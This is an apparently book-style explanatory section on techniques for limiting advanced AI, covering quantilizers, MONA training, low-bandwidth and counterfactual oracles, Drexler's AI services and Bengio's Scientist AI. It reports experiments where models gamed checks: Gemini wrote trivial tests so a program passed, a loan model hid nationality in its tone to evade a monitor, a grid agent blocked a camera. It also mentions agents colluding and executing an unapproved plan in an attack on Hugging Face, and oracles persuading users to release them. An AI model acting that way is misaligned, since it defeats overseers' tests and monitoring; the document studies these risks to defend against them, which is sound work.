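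The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation of all the recordings. On the robot task, copying the top 1% of 3,835 recordings worked substantially better than copying all of them, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. One of those two was pinball, the only task of the three that met the conditions of Taylor's theorem.

Those conditions are restrictive. The bound covers only harm, but people's actions may also have hidden benefits that offset the hidden harm. Suppose half of what people do has an unmeasured effect worth +100 and the other half has one worth −100, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. The harm would double, as the bound allows, but the average effect would fall from 0 to −100. A forum post, *when to use quantilization*, concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily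 good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. It considers that assumption about hidden effects the realistic one for a fully general autonomous system.

Repeated decisions are also a problem, as MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges in announcing Taylor's work. A quantilizer that makes ten separate choices with *q* = 0.1 could make a particular sequence of ten actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The operator can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but then a brilliant ten-step plan that people would hardly ever produce also stays rare.

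A quantilizer might also hand its task to an unrestricted optimiser. MIRI answers that this will seldom happen if such a step is very unlikely under the trusted distribution. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2015, because many people routinely give their work to AI agents, and a distribution based on their behaviour would include doing so.

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from. A language model that imitates human writing is an obvious candidate, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that selecting among its outputs gains little for the compute it takes, compared with using a bigger model. The operator has to generate about 100 answers to get one from the top 1%. One reply is that quantilizers are meant as a safer alternative to systems that do not imitate anyone, for tasks where people trust the distribution and mild selection is enough.

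Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such limits to weaken a system's planning too much, because they apply everywhere, including where there is no danger. Taylor had suggested a partial remedy, restricting the system's impact only in a chosen domain. But the operator would then have to know in advance where the danger lies, and quantilizers were attractive partly because they did not require that. DeepMind's researchers prefer to limit how far ahead training rewards a system for planning.

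### MONA

Reinforcement learning normally rewards an early step for whatever it leads to later. This teaches a system to plan, but it also teaches the system to prepare a trick in one step and profit from it in another. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a way to prevent this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training chooses each step to maximise:

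reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second part:

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the step leads to. Training therefore does not reward the system for setting up a later trick, unless the overseer mistakes the preparation for useful work.

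The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three experiments. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A second model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests covered the whole task. With ordinary training, Gemini learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer. For example, if the task is to decide whether a triangle has two equal sides, all ten tests can use triangles that do, and a program that always answers yes will pass. With MONA, Gemini scored lower on its own tests but higher on better tests that the researchers had held back. The setting was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

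In the second experiment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten version alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow matched the right decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with concern. The model trained with MONA did not do this, and it scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

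In the third, an agent in a simple grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole for nearly twice the reward, but the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. A further experiment with bidders in an auction was inconclusive, because bidders given ordinary training never settled on the collusion that MONA was supposed to prevent.

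For MONA to work, the overseer has to judge each step by its expected results. When Farquhar and colleagues instead let a fixed copy of the model finish each loan case and based approval on the actual result, the hidden signals came back. Drug researchers rely on results to learn which suggestions were good. People who use MONA can still test what a system finally produces, but they cannot use those results to reward the steps that led to it without reviving the incentive to cheat.

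MONA gives up strategies whose value nobody can see until they have worked. AlphaGo would probably never have learned move 37 this way, since the expert commentators could not tell that it was good. But an overseer can approve a step they would not have thought of. A chess coach who judges each move without looking at who won could still train a player to become better than the coach. Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. If the approval for each step correctly reflects how well an expert would do from there, then MONA, with perfect training, does at least as well as the expert and may do better. So a system trained with MONA can produce unanticipated results, as long as the overseer can recognise their promise beforehand.

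A system can still cheat within one step, for example by writing a program that contains the expected answer to each test. Operators can make the steps shorter, but Farquhar and colleagues admit that nobody knows how short they would need to be for a far more capable system. The training removes a reason to learn multi-step tricks, but a model may have learned them elsewhere.

The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead, partly because those systems could do only limited harm. The attack on Hugging Face the following year weakens that reason, since the agents carried out a long plan that no overseer would have approved. The attack is not evidence that MONA would have stopped them, because they acted during a test and their behaviour may have had causes besides the rewards in training.

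### Oracles

Another way to limit a system is to let it only answer questions. Researchers call such a system an oracle. Its answers can still cause harm, because people act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes two designs that should be safe even if some message would persuade the users to release the oracle and the oracle would send it if doing so earned a higher reward.

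The *low-bandwidth oracle* can only choose its answer from a list that people have written and judged safe. A choice among *n* answers carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among 1,024 answers at most ten. A single "yes" is too short to contain a persuasive argument.

A system can make a discovery even when its answer is short. The search that led to halicin began with about 6,000 molecules, and naming one of them takes less than 13 bits. People had listed every molecule but did not know which would kill bacteria. Having a system choose from a list is less useful when nobody can write the list. A new protein of 100 amino acids, with 20 possibilities at each position, takes up to 432 bits to specify, and nobody could check all 20¹⁰⁰ possible proteins for safety beforehand.

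Armstrong and O'Rourke show how operators might judge answers to vaguer questions. Suppose a foundation asks an oracle which research project on a list will do best. The foundation could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random. It could then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out, even if that judgement is subjective.

Splitting a long answer into short ones does not necessarily keep it safe. If people trust messages of up to five bits but need a ten-bit answer, they might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each oracle has 32 possible messages, all safe individually, but there are 1,024 combinations, and one of them might get both oracles released. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if people can verify the first half and reward the first oracle for it before asking the second.

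Limiting the number of bits in an oracle's answer does not limit the answer's effects. If a government connected an oracle to Wiener's button and asked it whether enemy missiles were on their way, one wrong bit could start a war. An operator has to consider whether each answer on the list is manipulative and also what people or machines will do with it.

Answers can also make themselves true. If a trusted oracle names a share that will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price. The *counterfactual oracle* avoids this problem and can give longer answers:

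1. The oracle makes a prediction.
2. With some small probability, the system hides the prediction from everyone. An automatic scorer waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. Otherwise the system shuts the oracle down without any reward, and only then do people read the prediction.

The oracle can get a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Its best policy is to predict what would happen if its answer stayed hidden. If *F* is the real value, *o* is the prediction, and the reward is −(*F* − *o*)², the oracle maximizes its average reward by giving the average value of *F* in those hidden cases.

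Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw a prediction, the counterfactual oracle learns to answer 6. If people read this, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the published answer is wrong. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would do better to answer 10.5, which would be exactly right, but only because publishing it raises the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

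People may not want an accurate public answer anyway. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks hope to prevent them and so make the prediction false. For example, a warning that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it is most useful when it leads to the repair.

The design limits people to questions whose true answers the scorer can measure without help from anyone who read the oracle's answer. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be prepared to try it even when the oracle's prediction stays hidden. They must not put the same question to a second oracle after hiding the first one's answer, or the first could score better by predicting the effects of the second. Learning is also slow, because an oracle whose answers stay hidden 1% of the time learns from only one question in a hundred. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI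 Systems* describes a variant that hides answers only in the model the system plans with, so the operator would not have to discard real answers.

### Comprehensive AI services and the case for agents

An oracle answers one question at a time, but much of the work people want from AI has many parts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute argued that people could have all the abilities of a general AI without building one agent that has them all. They could use what he called comprehensive AI services, a collection of services that each have a defined task and a limited amount of time and computing power. Developing new services would also be a service, so progress would not depend on an agent that improves itself.

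A company looking for a drug, for example, might use one service to search the scientific literature, another to propose molecules and a third to predict which are toxic. People would decide which molecules to make. Each service could produce results that nobody expected, but none would have the aim of curing the disease or the means to pursue it.

Drexler's proposal belongs to an older dispute over whether AI should be a tool or an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI might resemble Google Maps, which works out a route and leaves the driving to the user. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would outcompete tools. Agents would be faster because they do not have to wait for a person to approve each action, which is decisive in work such as share trading. They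 would also be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to think will learn better than one that takes whatever people give it.

Developers' choices since 2025 mostly support the first reason. When Sumner had Claude translate Bun, he would have had to read nearly 49,000 lines of code a day for 11 days to approve every change himself. The search through phage DNA and the Navier–Stokes proof also used large numbers of agents. In each case the operators could have asked a model for advice and done the rest themselves, but they would have finished much later, if at all.

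This does not settle the dispute in Gwern's favour in every case. AlphaFold only predicts structures, yet biologists find it very useful. Much of the work agents now do also resembles Drexler's services, because someone gives them a defined task and checks the result, as Epoch did with the Erdős problems. An operator can let an agent take a thousand unsupervised steps inside a container and still decide whether to use the result.

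A narrow task limits what the operator asks for, but the actions a system can take depend on what it can access. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents had defined problems to solve. Drexler also thought that operators could keep AI systems from colluding, for instance by building them differently and preventing them from sharing information. OpenAI's agents colluded despite an attempt to keep them apart, but they were a poor test of that idea because most of them ran on the same model.

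Competition remains the harder problem for Drexler's proposal. A company that keeps people in charge of each decision may lose customers to a faster one that does not, even if both would prefer to keep people in charge. Buyers, insurers or governments could counter this by making the faster company pay for accidents. This would be easiest when a mistake is expensive and easy to trace, as when an agent deletes a hospital's records.

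### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks, accepts that agents are attractive but thinks superintelligent ones would be too dangerous to build before people know how to control them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events but have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would form theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

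The answers would be probabilities that reflect doubt about which theory is right. Suppose two theories explain the results of a drug trial equally well. One implies that the drug is harmless, and the other that it will kill 2% of patients. A system that used only the first theory would report no danger, whereas one that gave the theories equal weight would report a 1% chance of death. The second answer is more useful to a doctor, who may decide that a 1% risk is too high without knowing which theory is true.

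Scientist AI would still do much of what people want from an inventive system. It could propose an explanation that no one had thought of and suggest an experiment to test it, and people would decide whether to run the experiment. Bengio and his colleagues also want to use it as a research tool for building more capable AI safely. They would also use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's next action and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

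A good predictor may still be easy to turn into an agent. Without changing the predictor, someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make them rich and connect its answers to a program that carries them out. Bengio and his colleagues can reasonably reply that this is misuse, and that people can restrict who may connect the predictor to what. A subtler danger is that the system might acquire goals in training, or influence the world through its answers as an ordinary oracle could. To reduce that risk, they propose using a training objective that does not depend on interaction with the world, and asking the system what would happen if nobody acted on its answer, much as one would ask a counterfactual oracle.

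Gwern's second reason also counts against the design, because a system that cannot choose its own experiments may learn more slowly than one that can. People can run the experiments it suggests, as they did with the network that found halicin, but they become the slowest part of the process. That delay may be acceptable in drug research, where cells take days to grow anyway, but it would be a serious handicap in software, where an agent can run a thousand tests in an hour.

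The 2025 paper offers a research plan and no experiments on a working Scientist AI. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June of that year to develop the idea. The guardrail would be the easiest part to test early, since researchers could attach it to existing agents in a closed system. They would first have to define harm, and then count both the harmful actions the guardrail allows and the harmless ones it blocks. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would stop nearly all ten, but also about 1,000 harmless actions, and someone would have to decide what to do about each of those.
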